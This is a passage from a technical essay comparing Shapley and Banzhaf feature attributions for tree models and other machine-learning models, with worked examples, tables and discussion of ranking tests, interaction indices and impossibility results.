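| Boston, one tree | 10 | 0.08 | 1.73 | – |
| NHANES, one tree | 40 | 0.33 | 4.33 | 11.62 |
| Health insurance, one tree | 60 | 1.10 | 6.79 | – |
| Flights, one tree | 100 | 0.84 | 6.39 | 14.11 |

For the boosted NHANES model, Shapley and Banzhaf values gave the same order in at least two-thirds of the top-ten lists. For the single flights tree, turning one order into the other took 6.39 swaps on average. A random ordering of ten features would take 7.07 swaps on average, so on this tree the Shapley ranking is a poor guide to the Banzhaf ranking.

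The number of swaps can overstate or understate how much two rankings differ. Moving one feature from first place to tenth takes nine swaps, even though the other nine features keep their relative order, while exchanging the first and the tenth takes only one. A high count may therefore reflect a few features that moved a long way. With 647 columns, many features also have scores so small that their order hardly matters.

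The two values agreed better when averaged over the whole data set. For three of the boosted models, they ranked the 20 most important features (or all features, if there were fewer) in the same order. For the NHANES tree of depth 40, the researchers could not tell the two charts of average importance apart, although the rankings for single predictions differed by 4.33 swaps in the top ten. The 2022 version of the paper, by Karczmarz and colleagues, reports "essentially the same average importance scores" for both kinds of model. This overstates the agreement for the single health insurance tree, for which the 2021 version had described major differences even in the averages.

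### Is rounding error the cause?

Karczmarz and colleagues concede that the results for deep trees seem to falsify their hypothesis. They blame rounding errors, which grow quickly with depth when Shapley values are computed. Rounding probably contributed, because three of the single trees had depth limits of 40 or more, and the Shapley programs of the time could become unreliable at such depths.

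But rounding can't explain everything in the table. The boosted flights model and the single Boston tree had a depth limit of only 10, at which the rounding errors described in the previous section should have been negligible. Their Banzhaf and Shapley rankings still differed by 3.08 and 1.73 swaps. The researchers also mention that their Shapley program and the standard one differed by less than 1 percent on average. That difference would probably be larger if rounding had changed most of the rankings, unless both programs made the same errors.

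There is another explanation, which needs no errors at all. The two rules agree exactly when a model combines at most two features at a time, and they drift apart as it combines more. Consider the leaf that an input actually reaches, and suppose that half of the training rows pass each test on the way there. With the path-dependent average, we can calculate how much more this leaf contributes to a feature's Shapley value than to its Banzhaf value:

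| Different features tested on the path | Shapley contribution divided by Banzhaf contribution |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.11 |
| 10 | 2.66 |
| 20 | 23.7 |

In trees of depth 4, a path can test at most four features, and the difference for this leaf is about a tenth. In very deep trees, the Shapley value can give long paths many times the weight that the Banzhaf value does, so features that matter mainly on long paths rank higher by Shapley value. This fits the pattern in the table at least as well as rounding does, since both effects grow with depth.

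One could separate the two explanations by computing accurate Shapley values for the same deep trees and counting the swaps again. Algorithms for this now exist, but the papers that introduced them measured numerical errors, not swaps. Wettenstein and colleagues say that the two rules often give similar explanations for tree models, and Zhu and colleagues say that the rankings are often similar. Both cite the earlier experiments. The claim is well supported for shallow boosted trees. For deep trees, nobody has shown how much of the disagreement would remain with accurate arithmetic, though the table of leaf contributions suggests that a good deal would.

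A newer comparison, *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva, 2025), avoids the rounding problem because it uses simple closed formulas. It starts from the smallest sets of features that someone could change to alter a prediction. For each such set, the value function adds the set's weight to a coalition's value if the coalition holds at least one of the set's features fixed. The features in a set therefore act like the interchangeable copies of one feature in the earlier example. Each feature in a set of k features receives the set's weight divided by k under the Shapley value and by 2ᵏ⁻¹ under the Banzhaf value.

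Huang and colleagues compared the top five features using a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1 and gives the most weight to the highest ranks. On a data set about reoffending, the overlap between the Shapley and Banzhaf versions was often 1. The overlap between either version and ordinary Shapley values based on average predictions varied widely from case to case. In that experiment, the top features depended more on the value function than on the choice between Shapley and Banzhaf.

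### Insertion and deletion tests

When the rankings do differ, an analyst needs a way to decide which is better. The usual tests are insertion and deletion. Insertion starts with no features, adds them from the top of the ranking down, and averages the output along the way. Deletion removes them from the top down and averages the output of what remains:

Ins = (1/n) Σ v(top k features)

Del = (1/n) Σ v(bottom k features)

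Both sums run over k from 1 to n. If the ranking is meant to show what raises the output, a high insertion score and a low deletion score are good. For the credit example, the results are as follows:

| Test and ranking | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion, Shapley order (A, B, C, D) | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Insertion, Banzhaf order (B, A, C, D) | 0 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 3.25 |
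| Deletion, Shapley order | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Deletion, Banzhaf order | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 2.5 |

The Shapley order does better than the Banzhaf order on insertion and equally well on deletion. It does better on insertion because the first step measures the effect of a feature on its own, and the clean record has the larger effect there.

With four features, suppose the Shapley and Banzhaf rankings differ only in the order of two neighboring features, and we judge them by insertion minus deletion. If the two features hold first and second place, or third and fourth, the result depends only on E, the total lead of one over the other when neither or both of the remaining features are present, and the Shapley order always wins. If they hold second and third place, the result depends only on M, the total lead when exactly one of the remaining features is present, and the Banzhaf order always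 wins. Neither rule is better in general, because each wins where the test evaluates the coalitions that rule weights more heavily than the other does.

In experiments on larger models, too, no weighting has ranked features best in every case. Li and colleagues tested the Banzhaf value and nine Beta Shapley values, including the ordinary Shapley value. The Beta Shapley value that did best on insertion often did not do best on deletion.

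These tests also cover few coalitions. With twenty features, insertion evaluates 20 of more than a million, all on a single path from the empty set to the full one. A ranking can therefore do well without describing a feature's average effect across coalitions, which a Banzhaf value measures. Other tests perturb the input and measure how much the prediction changes. In *Accurate Estimation of Feature Importance Faithfulness for Tree Models*, Gajewski, Karczmarz and colleagues (2025) computed one such test exactly for regression trees, without sampling. They also built a ranking based on the test and found it comparable to the ranking from Shapley values.

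### A limit on all linear attributions

Li and colleagues relate insertion and deletion to the selection task from the section on linear fits, now without a fixed number of features. The aim is to find the set S that maximizes

D(S) = ½ [v(S) − v(N without S)]

They observed the link between this task and the two tests in experiments but did not prove it. They did prove a limit on how well attribution scores can guide the selection.

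The theorem concerns procedures that use only the scores to decide whether D is higher for a set S₁ than for a set S₂. A procedure's rating is its lowest chance of being right among the value functions for which D is higher for S₁, plus its lowest chance among the other value functions. A perfect procedure rates 2, and a coin toss rates 1. If there are more than three features, then every attribution linear in v, including Shapley and Banzhaf values, has two sets for which no procedure can rate above 1.

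The proof relies on the fact that an attribution compresses 2ⁿ outputs into n scores, so many different value functions must receive a score of zero for every feature. If u is one of them, then by linearity −u is too. If S₁ has a higher value than S₂ under u, it has a lower value under −u, so nobody can tell from the scores which set has the higher value.

The earlier example with odd numbers of features shows this for Banzhaf values. Take three features x, y and z, and let u be 1 if an odd number of them are present and −1 otherwise, so that all Banzhaf values are zero. The set {x} has an output of 1 and its complement {y, z} has an output of −1, so D is 1. The set {x, y} has an output of −1 and its complement {z} has an output of 1, so D is −1. Replacing u with −u swaps the better and worse sets in each pair, but all Banzhaf values are still zero.

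Li and colleagues summarize their theorem by calling linear attributions "no better than random" at the selection task, which claims more than they proved. The theorem shows that at least one troublesome pair of sets exists, and it applies to the worst value functions for that pair. It doesn't measure how often such cases arise in trained trees, or how well the scores work on average. In the credit example, the three features with the highest Banzhaf values give an output of 5 together and the remaining features give 0, which is the best possible result. The theorem applies to both Shapley and Banzhaf values, so it gives no reason to prefer Shapley values. It also doesn't show that nonlinear attributions can avoid the problem, since they too have to compress 2ⁿ outputs into n scores.

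### TreeGrad-Ranker

Li and colleagues respond by searching for a good set directly. Their method, TreeGrad-Ranker, gives each feature its own inclusion probability and works as follows:

1. Set every probability to 1/2.
2. Calculate how fast the expected value of D would rise with each probability.
3. Move each probability in the direction that raises D, and keep it between 0 and 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, and score each feature by its average slope over all the steps.

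The slopes at the first step are the Banzhaf values, so a single step gives the Banzhaf ranking. Later steps put more weight on the coalitions the search is moving toward. In the credit example, with the published settings of 100 steps and a step size of 5, the first step pushes all four probabilities to 1. After that, each slope is the average of a feature's leave-one-out score and the change it makes on its own. This average is 1.5 for the clean record and 0 for the other features. The clean record ranks above the steady income from the second step, and the final scores are 1.51 for A, 0.02 for B and 0.01 each for C and D. This final order is the one that did best on insertion.

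The experiments covered nine data sets, with 200 predictions for each model. Li and colleagues gave the Beta Shapley values an advantage by choosing the best one for each prediction in hindsight. On single trees, TreeGrad-Ranker still did clearly better on insertion and about as well on deletion, though the paper's abstract reports better results on both. Some advantage for TreeGrad-Ranker was to be expected, because it optimizes a quantity chosen for its link to these tests. Each of its steps takes two passes through the tree, so 100 steps take roughly 200 times as long as one Banzhaf calculation, although a variant with a more adaptive step size had nearly converged after ten.

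TreeGrad-Ranker's scores are still weighted averages of marginal contributions, and interchangeable features still tie. But the weights now depend on the prediction, so the method is no longer linear, and an analyst can't score the trees of an ensemble separately and add the results. The search can also fail to start. In the example with odd and even numbers of features, every slope at the starting point is zero, so the probabilities never move and every feature gets a score of zero under both u and −u, as with the Banzhaf value.

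## What a Banzhaf attribution tells a reader about a prediction

A reader who sees "clean record: 2.125" next to a credit decision can easily take it for something else, such as the number of points the applicant would lose without the clean record. A correct report of this score for the applicant with all four features takes two sentences:

An applicant starts with none of the four features, and a separate fair coin flip decides whether she gets each of steady income, savings and a long stay. Giving her a clean record then raises the model's score by 2.125 points on average.

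Each part of this report reflects a choice, and a different choice gives a different number:

| Choice in the report | Alternative | Score of the clean record |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant being explained has all four features | She has no long stay | 2.25 |
| Absent features take the values of an applicant who has none of the four | They take the values of a random applicant, with all 16 combinations equally common | 0.59 |
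| Each other feature is present with probability 1/2 | Each is present with probability 3/4 | 1.17 |
| The output is the score in points | The output is 1 for approval and 0 for refusal | 0.125 |

The second alternative makes a large difference because a random applicant already has a clean record half the time. She also often has the other features, so a clean record adds less.

Sarpong and Commey argue that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method" and that researchers should publish their assumptions with their scores. They cite an experiment with six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

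### When one feature copies another

The choice of value function can change what a score means as well as its size. Suppose a model returns x₁ and ignores x₂, but the two are always equal in the data, as when a bank records the same income in two columns. Each feature averages 0 in the data and equals 1 in the input being explained.

| | Marginal average | Conditional average |
|---|---|---|
| v with neither feature | 0 | 0 |
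| v with x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| v with x₂ only | 0 | 1 |
| v with both | 1 | 1 |
| Banzhaf value of x₁ | 1 | 1/2 |
| Banzhaf value of x₂ | 0 | 1/2 |

The unused column scores 0 with the marginal average because changing its value doesn't affect the model's output. With the conditional average, the two columns get equal scores because learning either value gives the same information. Shapley and Banzhaf values are identical when there are two features, so switching to Shapley values would not remove this difference between the averages.

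An auditor who wants to know whether a model uses gender directly needs the marginal average. If the model instead uses a proxy, such as an occupation nearly always held by women, gender scores 0 with the marginal average but not with the conditional one. A weakness of the conditional scores is that they depend on columns the model never uses. A third copy of the income column would lower each conditional Banzhaf value from 1/2 to 1/4, while the marginal scores would be 1, 0 and 0.

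Liu and colleagues mention that the value function could instead be the loss of a model trained only on the features in S. A feature's Banzhaf value would then measure how useful the feature is for training, rather than its effect on the prediction for one applicant.

Retraining the original model can also change the marginal scores. Since the two columns are equal, the new model may use x₂ instead of x₁ and still make the same predictions for every applicant, which switches the scores from 1 and 0 to 0 and 1. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear, meaning that some of them nearly determine others. Here, a ranking that is faithful to each model has to change with retraining, because it puts x₁ first for one model and x₂ first for the other, while a ranking that stays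 the same has to leave the two features tied, as the conditional average does.

### Two trees that compute the same function

With the path-dependent average, the scores can differ even if two models agree on every possible input. Filom and colleagues demonstrate this in *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* with two trees that use the same two features in a different order. The fever-and-cough model from the first section shows how it happens. The model returns a risk of 80 for patients with both symptoms and 0 for everyone else. Suppose now that 40 percent of patients have both symptoms, 10 percent have only a fever, 10 percent have only a cough, and 40 percent have neither. For a patient with both, v is 32 with no feature present and 80 with both, whichever average the analyst uses. The other values are as follows:

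| Value function | v with fever only | v with cough only | Banzhaf value of fever | Banzhaf value of cough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, tree tests fever first | 64 | 40 | 36 | 12 |
| Path-dependent, tree tests cough first | 40 | 64 | 12 | 36 |
| Marginal | 40 | 40 | 24 | 24 |
| Conditional | 64 | 64 | 24 | 24 |

In the first tree, if only the fever is known, the calculation follows the fever branch, where four in five patients also have a cough. The result is 4/5 × 80 = 64, the same as the conditional average. If only the cough is known, the calculation averages over both branches of the fever test at the top. It weights the fever branch by one half, although four in five coughing patients have a fever, so the result is 40, the marginal average. The symptom that the tree tests first therefore gets three times the score of the other.

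The data favor neither tree, because the two symptoms are equally common and play the same part. Filom and colleagues likewise chose their numbers so that the trees are almost indistinguishable by the usual measures of how well a split separates the data. They report the reversal for Shapley values, but with two features it also holds for Banzhaf values. Their marginal scores are the same for both trees, because these scores depend only on the function a tree computes. Wettenstein and colleagues acknowledge that the path-dependent version is inconsistent and note that it is still the most widely used in practice, because it is efficient to compute.

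### Inputs that never occur

The marginal average avoids this inconsistency, but it evaluates the model on mixtures of two applicants. In the example with copied columns, it uses the model's output for x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, a combination that no real applicant has, so training doesn't directly constrain that output. A model that returns 2x₁ − x₂ makes the same predictions as the original for all real applicants, but its Banzhaf values are 2 and −1 instead of 1 and 0.

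These scores correctly describe how the second model would respond if someone edited one column and left the other alone, but a reader learns little from them about how the model treats real applicants. A developer can also manipulate the scores by changing the model's behavior on impossible inputs, without affecting any real decision. Sarpong and Commey count both unrealistic inputs and deliberate manipulation among the known failures of attribution methods.

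Coin flips produce such mixtures more often than the Shapley value does. Suppose the other features include ten pairs of identical columns, and the baseline differs from the applicant in all of them. A coin-flip coalition keeps every pair together only once in 1,024 draws. The Shapley value gives more weight to nearly empty and nearly complete coalitions, which split fewer pairs, so about 10 percent of its draws keep every pair together. Treating each pair as one feature would solve the problem for exact copies. Columns that are only correlated are harder to handle because no clear threshold determines when to merge them.

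### Half-present inputs

Even if all combinations are possible, a model with many features raises the problem of how complete the inputs are. The following table shows how many of 100 other features are present when the feature under study joins:

| Way of drawing the coalition | 40 to 60 present | 90 or more present |
|---|---|---|
| Fair coins (Banzhaf) | 96% | Practically never |
| All sizes equally likely (Shapley) | 21% | 11% |
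| Inclusion probability 0.7 | 2% | Practically never |
| Inclusion probability 0.9 | Practically never | 58% |

The function v determines what replaces the features that the coin flips leave out, which are about half of them. With a fixed baseline of zeros or gray pixels, much of the input is blank. With the marginal average, about half of the values come from the applicant and the rest from somebody else.

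To see how much this can matter, take a model with 101 interchangeable yes/no features that returns 1 if enough of them are present and 0 otherwise. A feature changes the output only if it brings the number present exactly to the threshold:

| Features needed | Banzhaf value of each | Shapley value of each | Weighted Banzhaf value at p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 0.08 | 0.0099 | Practically 0 |
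| 90 | 0.0000000000000001 | 0.0099 | 0.12 |

If the model needs 90 features, the Banzhaf values are so close to zero that a reader would think the features have no influence. If it needs 51, a weighted value at p = 0.9 would give the same false impression. The Shapley value is never close to zero here, but it is the same in both cases, so a reader can't use it to tell how many features the model needs.

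A higher inclusion probability p makes sense when the analyst cares about inputs that resemble the actual one. She should then state p along with the score. As p approaches 1, the score approaches the leave-one-out score, which misses redundant features. No value of p suits every model, but she can calculate the scores for several values and report whether the order of the features changes.

### Evidence from images and captions

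A picture with most of its patches missing is often unrecognizable. Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025) give this as their reason for using inclusion probabilities other than 1/2 in *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*. They study CLIP, a model that rates how well an image matches a caption. The players are the patches of the image and the words of the caption. The caption also becomes ambiguous if too many words are missing. Their method scores single players and pairs of players.

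In one test, patches and words were removed from 1,000 image-caption pairs in the order given by the explanation. Scores computed with p = 0.7 did better while at least half of the input remained, and scores computed with p = 0.3 did better after that. This is expected because the scores for each p fit the model best on the kind of inputs sampled with that p.

Their second test has a known answer. They combined four pictures into one image, named one to four of the objects in the text, and checked what share of the total score had the right sign for each object and patch. The averages over 500 inputs include these:

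| Explanation | One object named | Four objects named |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| Banzhaf values | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| Shapley interactions | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Banzhaf interactions, p = 0.3 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Banzhaf interactions, p = 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Banzhaf interactions, p = 0.7 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

The Banzhaf versions that sampled inputs with less removed did better than the other Banzhaf versions, which supports the concern about missing patches. But the Shapley versions did at least as well as any of them, even though they include many nearly empty inputs. The Shapley interactions also used a sixteenth as many similarity scores as the Banzhaf interactions and took roughly as long to run. For this model and task, the results slightly favor Shapley values over ordinary Banzhaf values.

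The problem may be smaller in other applications, such as ContextCite, which removes whole sentences from a language model's context. Half of the sentences in a document probably still make sense, whereas half of the words in a caption may not. An analyst can therefore reduce the problem by choosing larger players, but the explanation will be less detailed.

### What one number hides about pairs

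The same table shows a larger difference between scoring single players and scoring pairs. With four objects named, ordinary Banzhaf values scored 0.35, not far above the 0.25 of a random explanation, while Banzhaf interactions at p = 0.5 scored 0.83. One score per patch can mark the patch as important but cannot link it to a particular word.

*High Dimensional Model Explanations*, by Neel Patel, Martin Strobel and Yair Zick, gives the example of a film review that includes the phrase "not a bad movie". The review is positive, but LIME gives both "not" and "bad" strongly negative scores. Each word is negative in most other contexts, and the two express approval only when combined.

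To measure such joint effects, the Banzhaf interaction index compares the effect of adding two features together with the sum of their separate effects. For features i and j and a coalition T that contains neither, the difference is

v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T)

The index is the average of this difference over all 2ⁿ⁻² coalitions T, with equal weights. For the clean record (A) and steady income (B) in the credit example, there are four such coalitions:

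| T | v with A and B | v with A only | v with B only | v with neither | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 5 | 3 | 5 | 0 | −3 |
| D | 5 | 3 | 5 | 0 | −3 |
| CD | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | −5 |

The average is −2.75, so a clean record adds on average 2.75 points less for an applicant with a steady income than for one without. Combining this index with A's Banzhaf value of 2.125 gives the average effect for each group. A clean record adds 2.125 + 2.75/2 = 3.5 points without a steady income and 2.125 − 2.75/2 = 0.75 points with one. The Banzhaf value alone is halfway between these effects and describes neither group well.

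Steady income and savings, by contrast, have an interaction of +1.25, because the income helps more when the applicant also has savings. The sign of the interaction can distinguish models whose features have the same individual scores. Two features each have a Banzhaf value of 1/2 if the model returns 1 only when both are present, and also if it returns 1 when either is present. The interaction is +1 in the first case and −1 in the second.

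In 1999, Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens defined the index for groups of any size. Patel, Strobel and Zick prove that it is the only index with four properties, including a general form of 2-efficiency. They also show that if an analyst uses least squares to fit v with a formula that contains a term for every feature and every pair, the coefficients of the pairs are the Banzhaf interactions. In the credit example, such a fit accounts for about 87 percent of the variance of the 16 scores, compared with 70 percent for the straight-line fit. For a model that returns c if all three of its features are present, their paper wrongly gives the interaction of two of them as c. The formula gives c/2, since the third feature is missing from half of the coalitions.

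With more features, there are soon too many pairs to read. Four features form only six pairs, but Baniecki and colleagues count 25,425 for an image of 196 patches with a 30-word caption. They suggest calculating interactions only among the 72 patches and words with the highest single scores, which still leaves 2,556 pairs. This shortcut can miss some pairs, for example two features whose separate effects cancel out. For a credit decision, an analyst could report the few largest interactions next to the single scores.

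### Irrelevant features with nonzero scores

Some critics object that these scores fail even to separate the features that matter for a prediction from those that don't. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) starts from sets of features whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take. Such a set is minimal if removing any one of its features breaks the guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set, and irrelevant otherwise.

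One of their examples has three yes/no features, coded as 1 and 0. The model returns x₂ if x₁ is 1, and x₃ if x₁ is 0. For the input (1, 0, 1), it returns 0. The first two values guarantee this result, so x₃ is irrelevant, yet its Shapley value is 1/8. For the input (1, 1, 1), all three features are relevant, but x₁ has a Shapley value of 0.

Huang and Marques-Silva discuss only Shapley values, so whether the objection applies to Banzhaf values takes a separate calculation. With their value function, the marginal average over equally common inputs, x₃ makes the following changes for the input (1, 0, 1):

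| Features already present | v | v with x₃ added | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 3/4 | +1/4 |
| x₁ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| x₂ | 1/4 | 1/2 | +1/4 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average change is again 1/8. For the input (1, 1, 1), the Banzhaf value of x₁ is 0, because adding x₁ raises the output by 1/4 for one coalition, lowers it by 1/4 for another, and leaves it unchanged for the other two. Both complaints therefore apply to Banzhaf values.

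An irrelevant feature can even outrank a relevant one. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for any number of features from four upward, there are models for which Shapley values do this. Banzhaf values can do it too. One example is a model that returns 1 if x₁ and x₃ are 1 and x₂ is 0, or if x₂ is 1 and x₁ and x₄ are 0, and returns 0 otherwise. For an input of four ones, it returns 0. The value of x₂ together with that of either x₁ or x₄ guarantees this output, so x₁ is relevant and x₃ is irrelevant. But x₁ has a Banzhaf value of 0, and x₃ has one of 3/32. Their Shapley values are 0 and 1/12, and no inclusion probability below 1 puts the two features in the right order.

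These scores are still correct averages. In the three-feature example, x₃ affects the output whenever x₁ is 0, which remains possible when a coalition omits x₁. But it is a mistake to read the scores as showing which features guarantee the prediction. To find that out, an analyst can change the value function so that v(S) is 1 if the features in S guarantee the prediction and 0 otherwise. Adding a feature never lowers this v, so positive and negative changes cannot cancel, and irrelevant features never change it. The Banzhaf values are then 1/2, 1/2 and 0 for the input (1, 0, 1), and 1/4, 3/4 and 1/4 for (1, 1, 1).

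The drawback is that v is much harder to compute than an average over a sample, because the analyst has to establish that no combination of the remaining features would change the prediction. Huang and Marques-Silva point out that for one class of logical circuits, even deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-complete, so a fast general method is unlikely to exist.

### Inferring what the model would do

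Many readers use a score to predict how the model would respond to a change. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) consider two such predictions. The first is whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, which matters to an applicant who wants a better result. The second is whether small changes in a feature affect the output at all. They prove that, for sufficiently flexible models, no procedure based only on the scores can be guaranteed to beat random guessing. The theorem covers only attribution methods that are linear and "complete" (another word for efficient), although Sarpong and Commey summarize it as a limit on every method. The slope of the model at the input, for example, is outside the theorem and reliably answers the second question for small enough changes.

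Banzhaf values are not efficient, so the theorem as stated does not include them. This offers no protection, however, because the difficulty already appears in models that use a single feature, where Banzhaf and Shapley values are equal. Consider two credit models that use only income, and an applicant who earns $50,000. The baseline is $20,000, for which both models return 0:

| Income | $20,000 | $40,000 | $50,000 | $60,000 |
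|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score in the first model | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Score in the second model | 0 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

In both models, income has a Banzhaf value of 3 and every other feature has a value of 0. Raising income to $60,000 would add a point to the first model's output and subtract a point from the second's, but a reader couldn't tell which from the Banzhaf values. The same construction works for any behavior near $50,000, because one can always adjust the curve elsewhere to produce the desired Banzhaf value. The impossibility result therefore also applies to Banzhaf values computed with a fixed baseline or the marginal average.

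Such cases can be common. Bilodeau and colleagues also examine a simple family of one-feature curves with a randomly drawn coefficient. In more than a quarter of cases, the score and the slope have opposite signs, and this again holds for Banzhaf values because there is only one feature. In experiments with neural networks on eight data sets, Shapley-based scores and Integrated Gradients, another efficient method, came close to random guessing on both tasks. Simpler local methods sometimes did better on tabular data, but no method did well on images. The experiments did not include Banzhaf values, so it is not known how often they would mislead in trained networks.

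Knowledge about the model can rule out the problem. If a lender has built its model so that a higher income never lowers the score, the second curve is impossible. Otherwise, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on the changed inputs. To find out how a raise to $60,000 would change this applicant's score, the lender can enter the new income and run each model once, instead of averaging over coalitions.

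### Do readers understand the scores?

Karczmarz and colleagues say that one advantage of Banzhaf values is a "more intuitive interpretation". They base this on the definition and on the opinion of researchers who study voting power. Their experiments don't test it, and instead compare running times, rounding errors and rankings. They also interpret the value as a probability, which is incorrect for most models and suggests that the definition is easier to state than to apply.

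Baniecki and colleagues cite user studies which found that people need to see pairwise interactions to understand models that combine images and text. They leave the usability of their own Banzhaf interactions to future research. Evidence that people understand displayed interactions doesn't show that they would interpret a single Banzhaf value correctly.

To test directly whether readers understand Banzhaf values, a study could show them the four values from the credit example and ask how many points the applicant would lose without her clean record. She would lose 0 points, but readers can't work that out from the values, so those who understand them would answer that they can't tell.
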